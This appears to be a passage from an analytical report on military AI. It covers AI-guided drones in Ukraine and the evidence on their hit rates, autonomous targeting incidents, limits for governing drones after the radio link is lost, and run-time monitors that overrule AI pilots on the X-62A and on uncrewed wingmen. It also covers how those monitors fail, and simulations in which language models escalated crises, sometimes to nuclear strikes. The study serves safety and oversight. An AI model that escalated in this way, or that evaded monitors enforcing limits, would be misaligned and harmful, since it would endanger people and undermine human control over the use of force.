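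The crew loses control in two steps. First, when the pilot locks on to a target, the software takes over the steering, but the pilot can still intervene. In a demonstration in western Ukraine, a test pilot repeatedly let a drone dive at a moving car and took back control just before impact. Second, nobody can intervene once the radio link fails, which can happen within seconds of the lock if the drone is near a jammer.

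Because a person picks each target, these drones would normally count as semi-autonomous under the American directive. Ukraine had no legal or policy definition of autonomous weapons when CSIS studied the subject, so units had no clear standard for deciding when a new drone needed closer review.

Guidance also lets more soldiers fly attack drones, which an army short of people needs, because they can learn to use it in 30 minutes to a day. But a short course in locking on to a target doesn't teach them to tell an army lorry from a farmer's, and that skill matters more once a novice can hit almost anything in view.

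### The evidence on hit rates

CSIS reports that guidance raises the success rate of attacks from about 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent, and that units can often use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These figures are consistent, because if each drone succeeds with probability p, a unit needs 1/p drones on average, which is 1.3 at a success rate of 75 per cent and 8.3 at 12 per cent.

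The rates come from interviews with soldiers, officials and manufacturers, some of whom sell the guidance. CSIS describes no trial that compared drones with and without it under the same conditions. CSIS says guidance makes success three to four times more likely, but its ranges (10 to 20 per cent without guidance, 70 to 80 per cent with it) imply anything from 3.5 to eight times. The gain also depends on the pilot. Operators at the front told CSIS that small, cheap drones usually succeed in 10 to 15 per cent of missions, while highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50 per cent. For a pilot who already succeeds half the time, a rate of 70 per cent would be an improvement of only two-fifths.

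Success can also mean different things. Guided drones usually strike within what operators call a "reasonable impact radius", so they will probably hit a tank but may not destroy it. A manufacturer might also count only the attacks in which the pilot locked on to a target. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones, loses 40 before lock-on and hits the target with 45 of the other 60. The success rate is 75 per cent if only the locked-on drones are counted, but 45 per cent if all the launches are.

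Technicians who work with AI-guided weapons gave The New York Times a less favourable account. They called the weapons "brittle" and limited, and said that those steered by a skilled person are usually more accurate. Jamming could reconcile this with CSIS's figures if a skilled pilot with a clear video feed may be more accurate than the software, but the software is more accurate than any pilot who has lost the feed. The benefit would then vary along the front with how heavily the enemy jams.

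No better-documented figures seem to have appeared since. Units evidently find the guidance modules useful, but sales are weak evidence that the guidance works and don't establish that three attacks in four succeed. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, out of nearly two million drones. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated that the military wanted at least half of its 2025 purchases to have such guidance, according to Breaking Defense (2025). One manufacturer, NORDA Dynamics, had supplied more than 50,000 guidance modules by the end of 2025, although drones under full human control were still far more common.

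A unit could check this fairly easily by tossing a coin before each mission to choose a guided or an ordinary drone, and then counting every launch. If the true rates are 75 and 15 per cent, 40 launches of each kind would make the difference obvious.

### How far machines had gone in choosing targets

Until the summer of 2026, both armies used machine vision on a large scale only after an operator had chosen the target, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation. Some drones may have chosen their own targets earlier, but this is harder to confirm. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a Ukrainian test near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024, in which drones in a "Terminator mode" reportedly killed Russian soldiers without human oversight. The claim became public only in June 2026. If the claim is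 true, CSIS's 2025 statement that autonomy had not reached this battlefield was already out of date.

The best-documented case is a Russian drone attack on a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Operators had sent the drone towards the station, where software was supposed to pick the final target, probably propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a nearby building and exploded short of its target, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

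Ukrainian experts and officials supplied most of the evidence. They found no antennas for contact with an operator, and the group of about six drones transmitted no radio signals. An unencrypted computer contained pictures of the terrain and code that listed the kinds of objects to attack. Reporters photographed computers in the wreckage of two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed that it makes those computers. Civilian robots often use the same cheap computers, so the missing antennas and the target list are much stronger evidence than the computers themselves.

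The people at the petrol station died because of a navigation failure. Nothing suggests that the software mistook them for a target, and a drone that a pilot had locked on to the same tanks could have hit the same building. It isn't certain that the drone was fully autonomous under the American definition, since people chose the station and the software may only have chosen where to strike it. But whether it was fully autonomous made no difference to the people nearby, because nobody could have stopped it. Radio-silent drones may also give less warning. *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026), published three days before the attack, warns that they may evade conventional drone detectors.

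Definitions also explain an apparent contradiction in CSIS's 2026 paper. According to the paper, nobody has fielded "true end-to-end" autonomy, with Russia's V2U drone coming closest, yet Russia already fields fully autonomous systems. A drone with end-to-end autonomy would receive a goal, plan its own route, find a target and decide how to strike it. A weapon can select and attack a target without doing all of that.

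Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, has said that Ukraine is running its own tests in Russian-occupied Crimea of systems that select targets independently. In late 2026, most AI-guided attacks still began with a person's choice, but both sides were experimenting with leaving that choice to software. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027, according to *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026).

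### What can go wrong after the lock

Both armies drive many of the same Soviet-designed tanks and trucks, and each uses vehicles captured from the other. Software can learn to recognize a tank by its shape, but the shape doesn't show which side is using it. A pilot can often work this out from the tank's position and direction, so mistaken identity becomes much more likely if the software picks the target or finds a new one after losing the first. During the demonstration in western Ukraine, the pilot turned the drone around and the cursor briefly marked his own van as a possible target.

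Decoys such as inflatable tanks are usually less dangerous, because a drone that hits one in an empty field is wasted. Camouflage can do more harm, because if soldiers travel in ordinary vans, the other side has a reason to treat vans as targets, and civilians drive vans too. One Ukrainian system in CSIS's study already recognises civilian cars and minivans alongside tanks and artillery.

Smoke, fog and snow can hide the target or make it look different from the pictures developers used for training. The software may then lose the target or lock onto another object. Suppose a drone is following an army truck that passes behind some trees just as a delivery van emerges on the other side. The van roughly matches the truck's size, speed and expected position, so the drone follows the van instead.

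The demonstration could not have revealed this failure, because the software followed a single car in open country by daylight, with no traffic, parked cars, branches or power lines in the way. Half an hour of successful dives is good evidence that the software can follow a lone car, but does not establish how often the lock jumps in a village.

Finally, the situation can change even while the software works perfectly. A child may come out of a house beside the target, or the soldiers in a trench may raise their hands. The law protects soldiers who surrender, and some Russian soldiers have surrendered when only drones were in sight. A pilot with a working link could turn the drone away, but software that only follows an object cannot recognise surrender.

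### Thirty-three seconds without control

The time during which nobody can stop the drone is the remaining distance divided by its speed. A drone that loses its link 1 kilometre from the target and flies at 30 metres a second takes 1,000 ÷ 30, or about 33 seconds, to reach it. The table shows how far people and cars can move in that time.

| Distance left when the link fails | Time without control | A person walks | A car at 50 km/h travels |
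|---|---|---|---|
| 300 metres | 10 seconds | 14 metres | 139 metres |
| 1 kilometre | 33 seconds | 47 metres | 463 metres |
| 2 kilometres | 67 seconds | 93 metres | 926 metres |

Before locking on from 1 kilometre, the crew would therefore have to check for people on foot in an area about the size of a football pitch, plus the blast radius around it. At 2 kilometres, the area is four times as large. NORDA's software could lock on from 400 metres in early versions and from 2 kilometres by the summer of 2025. The longer range helps pilots stay clear of jammers, but it can lengthen the time without control if the link fails early. If only a small jammer beside the target cuts the link, the time without control is about 10 seconds, however early the pilot locked on.

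The risk from newcomers depends on how busy the place is. If people arrive beside the target at random, once every ten minutes on average, the chance that at least one arrives during a gap of t seconds is 1 − e<sup>−t/600</sup>. That is 1.7 per cent for 10 seconds, 5.4 per cent for 33 seconds and 10.5 per cent for 67 seconds. The chance might be close to zero on an abandoned road and would be far higher beside a market.

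Gunners can't recall an artillery shell either, and some shells fly for longer than 33 seconds. The comparison is fair for a building, but a shell fired at a moving vehicle still lands roughly where the gunners aimed, while the drone follows the vehicle. A truck at 60 km/h covers about 550 metres in 33 seconds, which is far enough for the drone to hit it in a village that the crew never checked instead of on an empty road.

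### Making such a drone governable

The patrol boat in the earlier example could fall back to a waiting area when it lost its link, but an attack drone that aborted its attack in the same situation would be useless here, because any jammer could stop it. The crew therefore has to set limits before the link fails, and the drone has to stay within them afterwards. Directive 3000.09 likewise limits attacks to an intended time and area. The figures in the table are illustrative.

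| Limit | Possible requirement | What the unit gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The warhead makes itself safe 35 seconds after the link fails | Attacks that lose the link more than about 1 kilometre out |
| Space | The drone breaks off if its target moves more than 150 metres from the point of the lock | Many moving vehicles, since a truck at 60 km/h covers 150 metres in 9 seconds |
| Target types | The pilot can lock on only to military vehicles, weapons and fortifications | Soldiers on foot or in civilian vans |
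| Lost lock | The drone breaks off if it loses sight of the target for a second, and never picks a new one by itself | Attacks through smoke or trees |
| Place | The guidance works only in zones that a commander has marked as clear of civilians, and never near the launch site | Attacks in inhabited towns |

An enemy who learns these rules can exploit any of them, for example by driving faster or making smoke, so the limits need to vary. A commander might allow a wide circle on an evacuated stretch of the front and forbid moving targets near a village. A crew that has just lost three drones to jamming will want to relax the limits, so only someone above the crew should be able to do so.

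Jamming also makes the limits harder to enforce, since it can disrupt satellite navigation along with the radio link. The drone then has to estimate its position from its camera and its own movements. If the estimate can be wrong by 50 metres, the commander should set the drone's boundary at least 50 metres inside the real one.

Breaking off an attack is also dangerous, because a drone without a link may have to crash, and its live warhead can kill whoever finds it. Some of the Russian drones in the Zaporizhzhia attack failed to detonate and stayed largely intact. The requirement therefore has to cover the warhead as well as the flight.

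Testers can check most of this without explosives. They could fly an unarmed drone at cars in traffic, let one car pass behind another, release smoke, cut the link and move a dummy out beside the target. By the 3/n rule, 300 passes in which the lock never jumps would support a claim that it jumps in fewer than one attack in 100. The drone can make many passes in one flight, so the tests might take only days, though testers would have to vary the scenes and repeat the tests in snow.

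### The view of the Red Cross

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the laws of war, has argued for similar limits. Since 2021 it has urged states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For all other autonomous weapons, it recommends limiting the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations in which they are used, for example by allowing them only where there are no civilians.

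The ICRC's definition covers weapons that select targets without human intervention, so it probably excludes a drone that follows the one object its pilot chose. A drone that can switch to another object after losing its lock comes much closer to meeting the definition. The Chasiv Yar test, if it happened as reported, would violate the proposed ban on targeting people. The ICRC also wants people to be able to intervene in time and switch the weapon off, which a crew can't do after losing the radio link. Under that rule, an autonomous drone would need something like a cable, or would have to stay out of heavily jammed areas.

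On 18 November 2026, the ICRC warned that states must act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force (*Autonomous weapons*, 2026). That week in Geneva, a conference of the 128 parties to the UN convention on certain conventional weapons failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to opposition from the United States and Russia. Days later, the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put hostilities beyond human control (*ICRC president*, 2026).

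Many Ukrainians working on these weapons think they have no choice. Fedorov told The New York Times that Ukraine must field AI-powered drones quickly and in large numbers or risk defeat. A 2026 LB.ua interview with the communications director of The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian guidance company, is titled *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* ("It is already impossible to stop development"). His company profits from that development, but he may well be right. Even so, most of the ICRC's limits concern where, when and against which targets armed forces use a weapon, and a state can adopt those limits while development continues.

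### Testing by use at the front

Ukrainian developers often learn whether a weapon works by giving it to a unit at the front. Bumblebee drones had flown more than 1,000 combat missions by the spring of 2025, according to a manufacturer's pamphlet, and NORDA had reached the fifth version of its software by that summer. Could testing at the front replace TEVV, the formal testing and evaluation of a system before units rely on it?

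The front shows how a weapon handles jamming and decoys better than any test range does. Distribution shift is less of a danger than usual because the weapon faces the actual enemy, and developers can retrain their models when the enemy's tricks change. Formal requirements can lag far behind conditions at the front. The American company Skydio built its X2 drone to US military requirements from the early 2010s, and Russian jamming cut its communications and reduced its range. CSIS reports that Skydio's staff made more than 30 visits to Ukraine and used what they learned to develop a successor that can resist jamming. Delay also leads to more deaths, since Russia has far more soldiers and Ukraine wants to replace people with machines in the most dangerous places.

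Mistakes are hard to count at the front because the drone destroys itself and the radio link often fails before the most important part of the flight. At Borysivka, a second drone filmed the explosion, but it was unclear whether the attack had hurt any Russian soldiers. NORDA's bulletin board lists early hits on artillery, trucks, radar units and a tank, but the developer may never find out if a drone hits the wrong house in an occupied village.

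Missing reports can distort the results badly. Suppose a unit launches 1,000 guided drones and loses 300 before the lock. Of the other 700, 500 hit the chosen target, 150 miss and 50 hit the wrong target. The developer receives reports on 400 of the hits, 30 of the misses and 5 of the strikes on the wrong target. From these reports, the drone seems to succeed in 92 per cent of attacks and to hit the wrong target in about 1 per cent. In fact, half the launches succeeded, and 7 per cent of the locked attacks hit the wrong target. Another 10,000 flights would not correct this error if units kept reporting in the same way. This is survivorship bias, in which the cases that reach the analyst differ systematically from those that don't.

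Frontline use also exposes people to failures that a range test could have found first, including civilians near the target who never agreed to take part. The enemy can also recover drones and study them, as Russian technicians did when they took apart a damaged Bumblebee and wrote a report on its components.

CSIS argues that excessive caution is dangerous too, because Russia learns from every engagement. It advises the United States to experiment now, but in training areas that American forces control, and to evaluate weapons systematically after missions. Ukraine can't wait for a long test programme, but developers could spend a few days on a range checking the functions that protect bystanders, such as breaking off an attack when the drone loses its lock on the target. They could then test the drones against jammers and decoys at the front.

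Better records would make the frontline evidence more useful. When the drone locks on to a target, while the link still works, it could transmit a picture of the target with the time, place and software version. Delta, Ukraine's shared battlefield system, already collects drone video and could store these records. The unit could also choose some attacks at random before launch and send a second drone to film each one. If 300 such films showed no attack on the wrong object, the 3/n rule would again support an upper limit of about one wrong target in 100 attacks, at least until the next software update.

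## AI pilots in combat aircraft: limits enforced in flight

A combat aircraft has to fly for hours, often near crewed aircraft, and come home, whereas a guided drone in Ukraine flies by itself for about a minute at most before it explodes. Engineers can't foresee every command that learned software will give a combat aircraft, so they need a way to keep the aircraft within safe limits whatever the software does. The US Air Force and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for experimental technology, began work on AI pilots in 2019 in a programme called Air Combat Evolution (ACE).

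### The X-62A dogfights

ACE started in simulators, where an AI pilot beat an experienced F-16 pilot in August 2020. For real flights it used the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. In December 2022 four teams loaded their software into it and flew it against simulated opponents with simulated weapons, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). In September 2023 the X-62A flew mock dogfights (close-range air combat) against a crewed F-16. The testers began with defensive manoeuvres, then flew offensive ones and finally nose-to-nose passes. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet (610 metres) of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, which would put them just over a second apart if that was their closing speed.

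The Air Force's own account, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, or almost 5,000 per flight. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) dates the 21 flights from December 2022 to September 2023, while Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* places all of them before the dogfights. It is therefore unclear how many flights involved a crewed opponent.

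Safety pilots in the cockpit had a switch that could disconnect the AI, and they never used it during the dogfights. ACE's manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, said they hadn't had to take over in the earlier flights either. By the 3/n rule, zero takeovers in 21 flights rules out only a takeover rate above about one flight in seven. Strictly, the count restarts with each software change.

The X-62A also has automatic safeguards from the 1990s, called "safety trips". According to the aviation news site The Air Current, they monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disconnects the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and hands control to the safety pilot. Officials don't seem to have published how often the AI set off a safety trip. Without that number, the fact that the switch went unused is weak evidence of how well the AI flew.

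In a video, DARPA made the stronger claim that the X-62A never violated human norms for safe flight, according to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024). The Pentagon added that the team had found ways to train the AI to meet "ethical requirements" and to test whether it did. These covered the rules for mock combat, the zones for using weapons and the need for a clear line of fire. Shield AI, one of the developers, gives a more modest aim of "near-zero safety violations" in *Autonomy for the World*. Its strict grounds for breaking off a fight include dropping below 10,000 feet or coming within 1,000 feet of another aircraft.

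The developers aimed for nearly zero violations and may well have achieved zero in the real flights, but outsiders can't verify this. Officials cited national security in withholding even the record of wins and losses. That record would also help outsiders judge safety, because an AI could follow every rule simply by avoiding combat.

### What the simulators missed

The AI pilots learned by trial and error in billions of simulated fights, with rewards for doing the right thing. They consistently beat human pilots in the simulator, but it had no rule against overloading the airframe, so some of the winning manoeuvres might have broken a real jet. Programmers added the rule before the live flights.

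Other differences appeared only in the air. After the first flights, DARPA reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". In an example from Shield AI, its AI closed in too aggressively for a gun attack, and test pilots suggested a rule of thumb that tied closing speed to the distance from the opponent. Engineers built the rule into the training, and the company says precision and safety improved immediately.

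Bill Gray, the chief test pilot, told reporters that until you fly, "it's all guesswork" (Fortune, 2024). The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) credits the safety trips with making flight tests quick. Engineers can fly an AI pilot, update it with the flight data and fly it again within hours. Such fast retesting is defensible because the limits stay the same while the AI changes.

In a February 2026 press release, Lockheed Martin claimed "robust sim-to-real transfer" for a missile-evasion AI that had flown the X-62A through more than 100 test points (The Aviationist, 2026). The flights also tested software that measures how closely an AI pilot's behaviour in the air matches its behaviour in simulation. This software could be more useful for safety than the company's own claim, because it could warn a crew of distribution shift during a flight.

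Flight tests also have gaps. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the X-62A's tests covered only air combat, without real sensors, contested environments or uncooperative opponents. An AI pilot that is given its opponent's exact position has not been tested on finding one despite jamming and decoys. The next test aircraft come closer to real conditions. In July 2026 DARPA (2026) announced that an AI had flown a standard F-16 fitted with a kit that automates its sensors as well as its controls. Even so, the programme's manager said that "many hard questions remain" about how trustworthy combat AI would be in war.

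### Uncrewed wingmen and the crash of April 2026

The Air Force plans to use AI pilots in Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), uncrewed jets that accompany crewed fighters and take directions from the fighters' pilots. General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025. Anduril's YFQ-44A had also flown by the end of October (Losey, 2025, *Anduril's drone wingman begins flight tests*).

The tests soon included missile firings and flights with crewed fighters. In July 2026 a YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile for the first time, over the Mojave Desert (D'Urso, 2026, *YFQ-44A CCA Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM for the First Time*). By September the General Atomics jet was flying alongside crewed fighters (Trevithick, 2026, *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters*), and in October an F-22 pilot gave Anduril's jet high-level directions in flight (Stassis, 2026,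 *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*). A YFQ-42A then fired a real AIM-120 from its internal weapons bay at a digital target, as reported on 1 December (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*). Because the target was digital, the test is evidence about releasing a weapon safely, not about identifying an enemy aircraft.

The Air Force calls these jets semi-autonomous, a term with two meanings. Applied to flying, it means the aircraft carries out tasks that a person assigns. In Directive 3000.09, it means a person selects the targets. A jet could fly a whole mission by itself and still count as semi-autonomous under the directive if a pilot chose everything it attacked.

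On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to the autopilot, which had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. Flights resumed six weeks later with corrected software. No other CCA crash in 2025 or 2026 appears to have become public.

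The fault was in a new high-performance autopilot that General Atomics had developed for this aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*. The AI pilot, which is separate software, was not to blame. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* explains that a CCA has two layers of software. The AI pilot chooses manoeuvres that carry out a person's basic directions, and the flight software beneath it, which includes the autopilot, does the basic flying. A wrong figure for weight or balance can make an autopilot move the control surfaces too much or too little, and an aircraft that has just taken off has little height in which to recover.

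A safeguard that monitored only the AI pilot would probably not have saved the jet, because any rescue manoeuvre would have gone through the same autopilot. The Air Force said the crash supported its strategy of accepting risk in testing instead of in operations. That strategy is reasonable for an uncrewed aircraft over a desert, but less so for one flying next to a crewed fighter, as the YFQ-42A was doing five months later.

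### How a monitor overrules an AI pilot

In run-time assurance, engineers put a simple, verified program between the AI pilot and the controls. The Air Force already uses one such system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), to protect human pilots. In May 2016 a student passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly 9 g, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

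Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, explain that the same method works whether a person or a neural network is flying. With an AI pilot, the steps might be as follows:

1. The AI pilot proposes a command, such as a roll to the left and a 4 g pull.
2. The monitor reads the aircraft's height, speed and attitude and predicts where the command would take it.
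3. From that point, it simulates a backup manoeuvre, such as levelling the wings and climbing. It checks that the aircraft would stay within every limit until it reached a state it can safely hold, such as a level circle.
4. If the prediction passes, the AI's command goes to the controls unchanged. If it fails, the verified backup takes over.
5. The AI pilot gets control back once the aircraft is safe. In some designs it also has to wait for a further condition, such as an operator's permission.

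The third step is necessary because an aircraft can still be within its limits when it is too late to keep it there. Suppose the floor is 500 metres and a jet at 900 metres is diving at 200 metres a second. If it needs two seconds to roll upright, it will reach the floor before it can start to pull up.

Engineers have to verify the monitor and the backup, but they don't have to verify the AI pilot to the same standard or repeat the verification each time the AI changes. In 2024 Colonel James Valpiani, who ran the Air Force's test pilot school, said there was no pathway for certifying an aircraft controlled by machine learning. Hobbs and colleagues think run-time assurance offers one in the near term, but they warn that engineers still need some confidence in the AI pilot itself. If the AI constantly pushed against the limits, the aircraft might never crash, but the backup would be flying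 much of the mission.

### The barrier condition

Some monitors use a formula instead of simulating a manoeuvre. If h is the margin to a limit, the barrier condition requires dh/dt ≥ −αh, where dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes and α is a positive number the designers choose. The smaller the margin, the more slowly the aircraft may use it up. At the limit, h is zero, so the margin must not shrink at all. *Run Time Assurance for Simultaneous Constraint Satisfaction During Spacecraft Attitude Maneuvering* (2024) applies constraints of this kind to turning spacecraft. These constraints rest on a mathematical result called Nagumo's condition. Roughly, if the margin never shrinks at the boundary of the safe region, a craft that starts inside can't leave.

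For an altitude floor of 500 metres and an α of 0.1 per second, the rule gives these limits:

| Altitude | Margin h | Fastest permitted descent | With a 2-second response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 m | 400 m | 40 m/s | 33 m/s |
| 700 m | 200 m | 20 m/s | 17 m/s |
| 600 m | 100 m | 10 m/s | 8 m/s |
| 500 m | 0 m | 0 m/s | 0 m/s |

An aircraft that starts at 900 metres and always descends as fast as the rule permits has a margin of 400e<sup>−0.1t</sup> metres after t seconds. It descends to 600 metres in about 14 seconds and never quite reaches the floor.

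The basic rule assumes that the aircraft can change its descent rate instantly, but a real one needs time to roll upright and pull up. One remedy is to calculate the margin from the altitude the aircraft will have reached once it has responded. If the response takes two seconds and the descent rate is v, the rule at 900 metres becomes v ≤ 0.1 × (400 − 2v), which limits the descent rate to about 33 metres a second. The last column of the table shows the results.

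The aircraft must also be able to pull up hard enough to follow the basic rule. When it is descending at 40 metres a second, the rule requires it to slow its descent by 4 metres a second every second, which is easy for a fighter. With an α of 1, the rule would permit a descent of 400 metres a second at the same height and then require a pull of about 40 g. A small α is safer but keeps the aircraft from diving quickly even when it has plenty of room.

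### Testing a monitor on the X-62A

In September 2024 a team tested a monitor based on barrier functions 14 times over five flights of the X-62A. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a human pilot tried to break the limits, which included a floor of 18,700 feet, a ceiling of 22,700 feet, a boundary on the map and a maximum of 4 g. The backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn.

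This monitor mixes the pilot's command with the backup's instead of switching between them. The backup's share is e<sup>−βh</sup>, where h is the smallest margin the aircraft would have to any limit if it began the backup manoeuvre immediately, and β sets how sharply the share grows as h shrinks. When the margin is large, the share is close to zero and the pilot flies normally. As the margin falls to zero, the share rises to one and the backup takes full control.

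The aircraft stayed above the floor, below the ceiling and inside the boundary, even when the pilot banked hard towards it. It exceeded the g limits by fractions of a g, because the monitor's model of the controls was simpler than the real controls. Near the floor it bounced gently as control shifted between the pilot and the backup. The monitor also intervened earlier than necessary at the floor. In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly, which could be dangerous in a fight.

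The monitor works the same way whether a person or an AI proposes the commands, so these flights are useful evidence for AI pilots too. But a person can try only a few attacks on the limits, while an AI in a simulator can try millions, including some no pilot would think of. Before a monitor flies with an AI pilot, testers could train another AI solely to defeat the monitor.

Engineers disagree about the best design. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a monitor that switches to a backup can "chatter", flicking rapidly between the two controllers, and they think barrier-function filters avoid this. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) says those filters also chatter and need a lot of computing power. It describes mixed control as hard to verify and recommends switching where computing power and time are limited. The bouncing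 near the floor suggests that mixing doesn't remove the problem either.

### Height is measurable, lawfulness is not

A monitor can enforce a rule only if it can calculate from its sensor data how close the aircraft is to breaking the rule, and has a manoeuvre that preserves that margin. The distances in the table are illustrative.

| Rule | Can a monitor enforce it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Stay above 500 metres | Yes | The aircraft can measure its height and climb |
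| Stay out of neutral airspace | Yes, while navigation works | The border is a line on a map |
| Keep 300 metres from other aircraft | Mostly | The monitor must know where they are, and a hostile pilot can close the gap |
| Fire only inside a set zone, with no friendly aircraft in the way | Partly | It can block a launch, but only for the friendly aircraft it detects |
| Attack only lawful targets | No | That depends on identity, conduct and expected civilian harm |
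| Avoid alarming an opponent | No | That depends on how another person interprets a manoeuvre |

The Pentagon's "ethical requirements" for the X-62A, such as clear avenues of fire, mostly concern geometry. Meeting them is good evidence that an AI pilot can be reliable and governable in a narrow sense, but not that it would choose lawful targets. A safety case would need separate support for claims about targets.

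A CCA could comply with every distance limit in the table and still make another pilot think an attack has begun. It might, for example, turn its nose towards a foreign patrol aircraft over international waters and lock on with its radar from 2 kilometres away. In 2003, an F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery after its radar locked on to him. Designers can add stand-in rules, such as no radar locks in peacetime. But a routine manoeuvre can look like the start of a war a month later, so commanders have to set such rules for each mission.

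Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, argued in 2023 that people are too slow to intervene in air combat, saying, "If a human being is in the loop, you will lose." He said the best pilots need a few tenths of a second to act, while AI needs about a microsecond. This difference is a strong reason to leave steering to an AI pilot and a monitor, but a weaker reason to leave them the choice of target, particularly when a human pilot can pick one before the aircraft meet.

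### When the monitor is wrong

A monitor can fail to enforce a limit if its measurements are wrong. If the altimeter reads 200 metres too high, an aircraft with a 500-metre floor will level out at 300 metres. A failed navigation unit could make a rescue system roll a jet upside down and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore checks its supporting equipment and does not intervene if a part it needs has failed. In an ordinary F-16, the pilot then flies on without the protection. A CCA has nobody aboard, and its human supervisor may have lost the link, so it needs a second source of height data and a fallback that works without the first source. The X-62A's safety trips wouldn't be enough, because they hand control to a person.

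Needless takeovers are a danger too. The designers of Auto GCAS ranked "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and preventing collisions third. To find out when a rescue becomes a nuisance, researchers had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. They concluded that the system should step in less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. One pilot thought that a single false rescue would lead pilots to switch the system off. An AI pilot won't do that, but a false rescue can still break off an attack or scatter a formation. Testers could replay recorded dogfights through a monitor and count how often it steps in too early.

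Finally, a limit can put an aircraft at a disadvantage in combat. An enemy who discovers that a CCA never goes below 500 metres can escape at 400, and one who knows the backup manoeuvre can prepare for it. A monitor that restricts hard turns to protect the airframe may prevent the aircraft from evading a missile. Auto GCAS lets the pilot choose between a normal mode and one with smaller safety buffers for low flying, and a commander could loosen a CCA's limits in a similar way before a mission. Because nobody is aboard a CCA, the Air Force can reasonably accept a higher risk of it hitting the ground, but not of it hitting a crewed fighter. The minimum distance from friendly aircraft should therefore stay fixed even when the other limits change.

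## Language models that advise commanders in crises

A language model can write advice for a general in seconds, such as that the enemy is probably bluffing and that a show of force would deter them. A flight monitor can check an AI pilot's command against a height limit before the aircraft carries it out, but no comparable limit exists for this advice. Requiring the advice to be "reliable" gives testers little guidance, because competent officers often disagree about what good advice would have been.

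### From summaries to courses of action

Staff officers condense hundreds of reports into a page, draft orders, estimate what the enemy will do, and write courses of action, the alternative plans that a commander compares. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists US programmes that use language models for this work. Defense Llama, which Scale AI adapted from a Meta model in 2024, generates courses of action and analyses adversaries. Thunderforge, a prototype the Pentagon commissioned in March 2025 from a team including Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft, drafts operations plans and tests them in simulated war games.

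Drinkall distinguishes software that helps a staff understand the situation from software that suggests what to do. Dividing these uses further shows where testing becomes difficult.

| Use | Possible mistake | How a tester could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | The summary drops a warning that a source is unreliable | Compare it with the original reports |
| Drafting an order | "Prepare to attack" becomes "attack" | Compare it with the commander's decision |
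| Estimating the enemy's intentions | The model mistakes an exercise for an invasion | Wait for events, which sometimes settle the matter |
| Proposing courses of action | The most restrained plan is missing | Ask experts, who may disagree |

A team can write an ordinary requirement for summaries, such as "at least 98 of 100 keep every warning about a source", but courses of action have no agreed correct answer to check against. Suppose a neighbouring state moves two brigades to the border. One planner sends reinforcements, another phones the other side, and a third does both. Each can defend their plan, and nobody will learn what the rejected plans would have led to. Researchers have therefore mostly measured tendencies, such as how often a model chooses force and what changes its choice.

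### Payne's nuclear-crisis games

Two simulations from 2024 started this line of research. Rivera and colleagues put five models in charge of imaginary countries and found that all of them tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly and in rare cases to nuclear strikes. Lamparth and colleagues gave models and national-security experts the same US–China crisis. The models' answers could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed with details of the scenario. These models are long out of date, but few later studies have compared models with humans.

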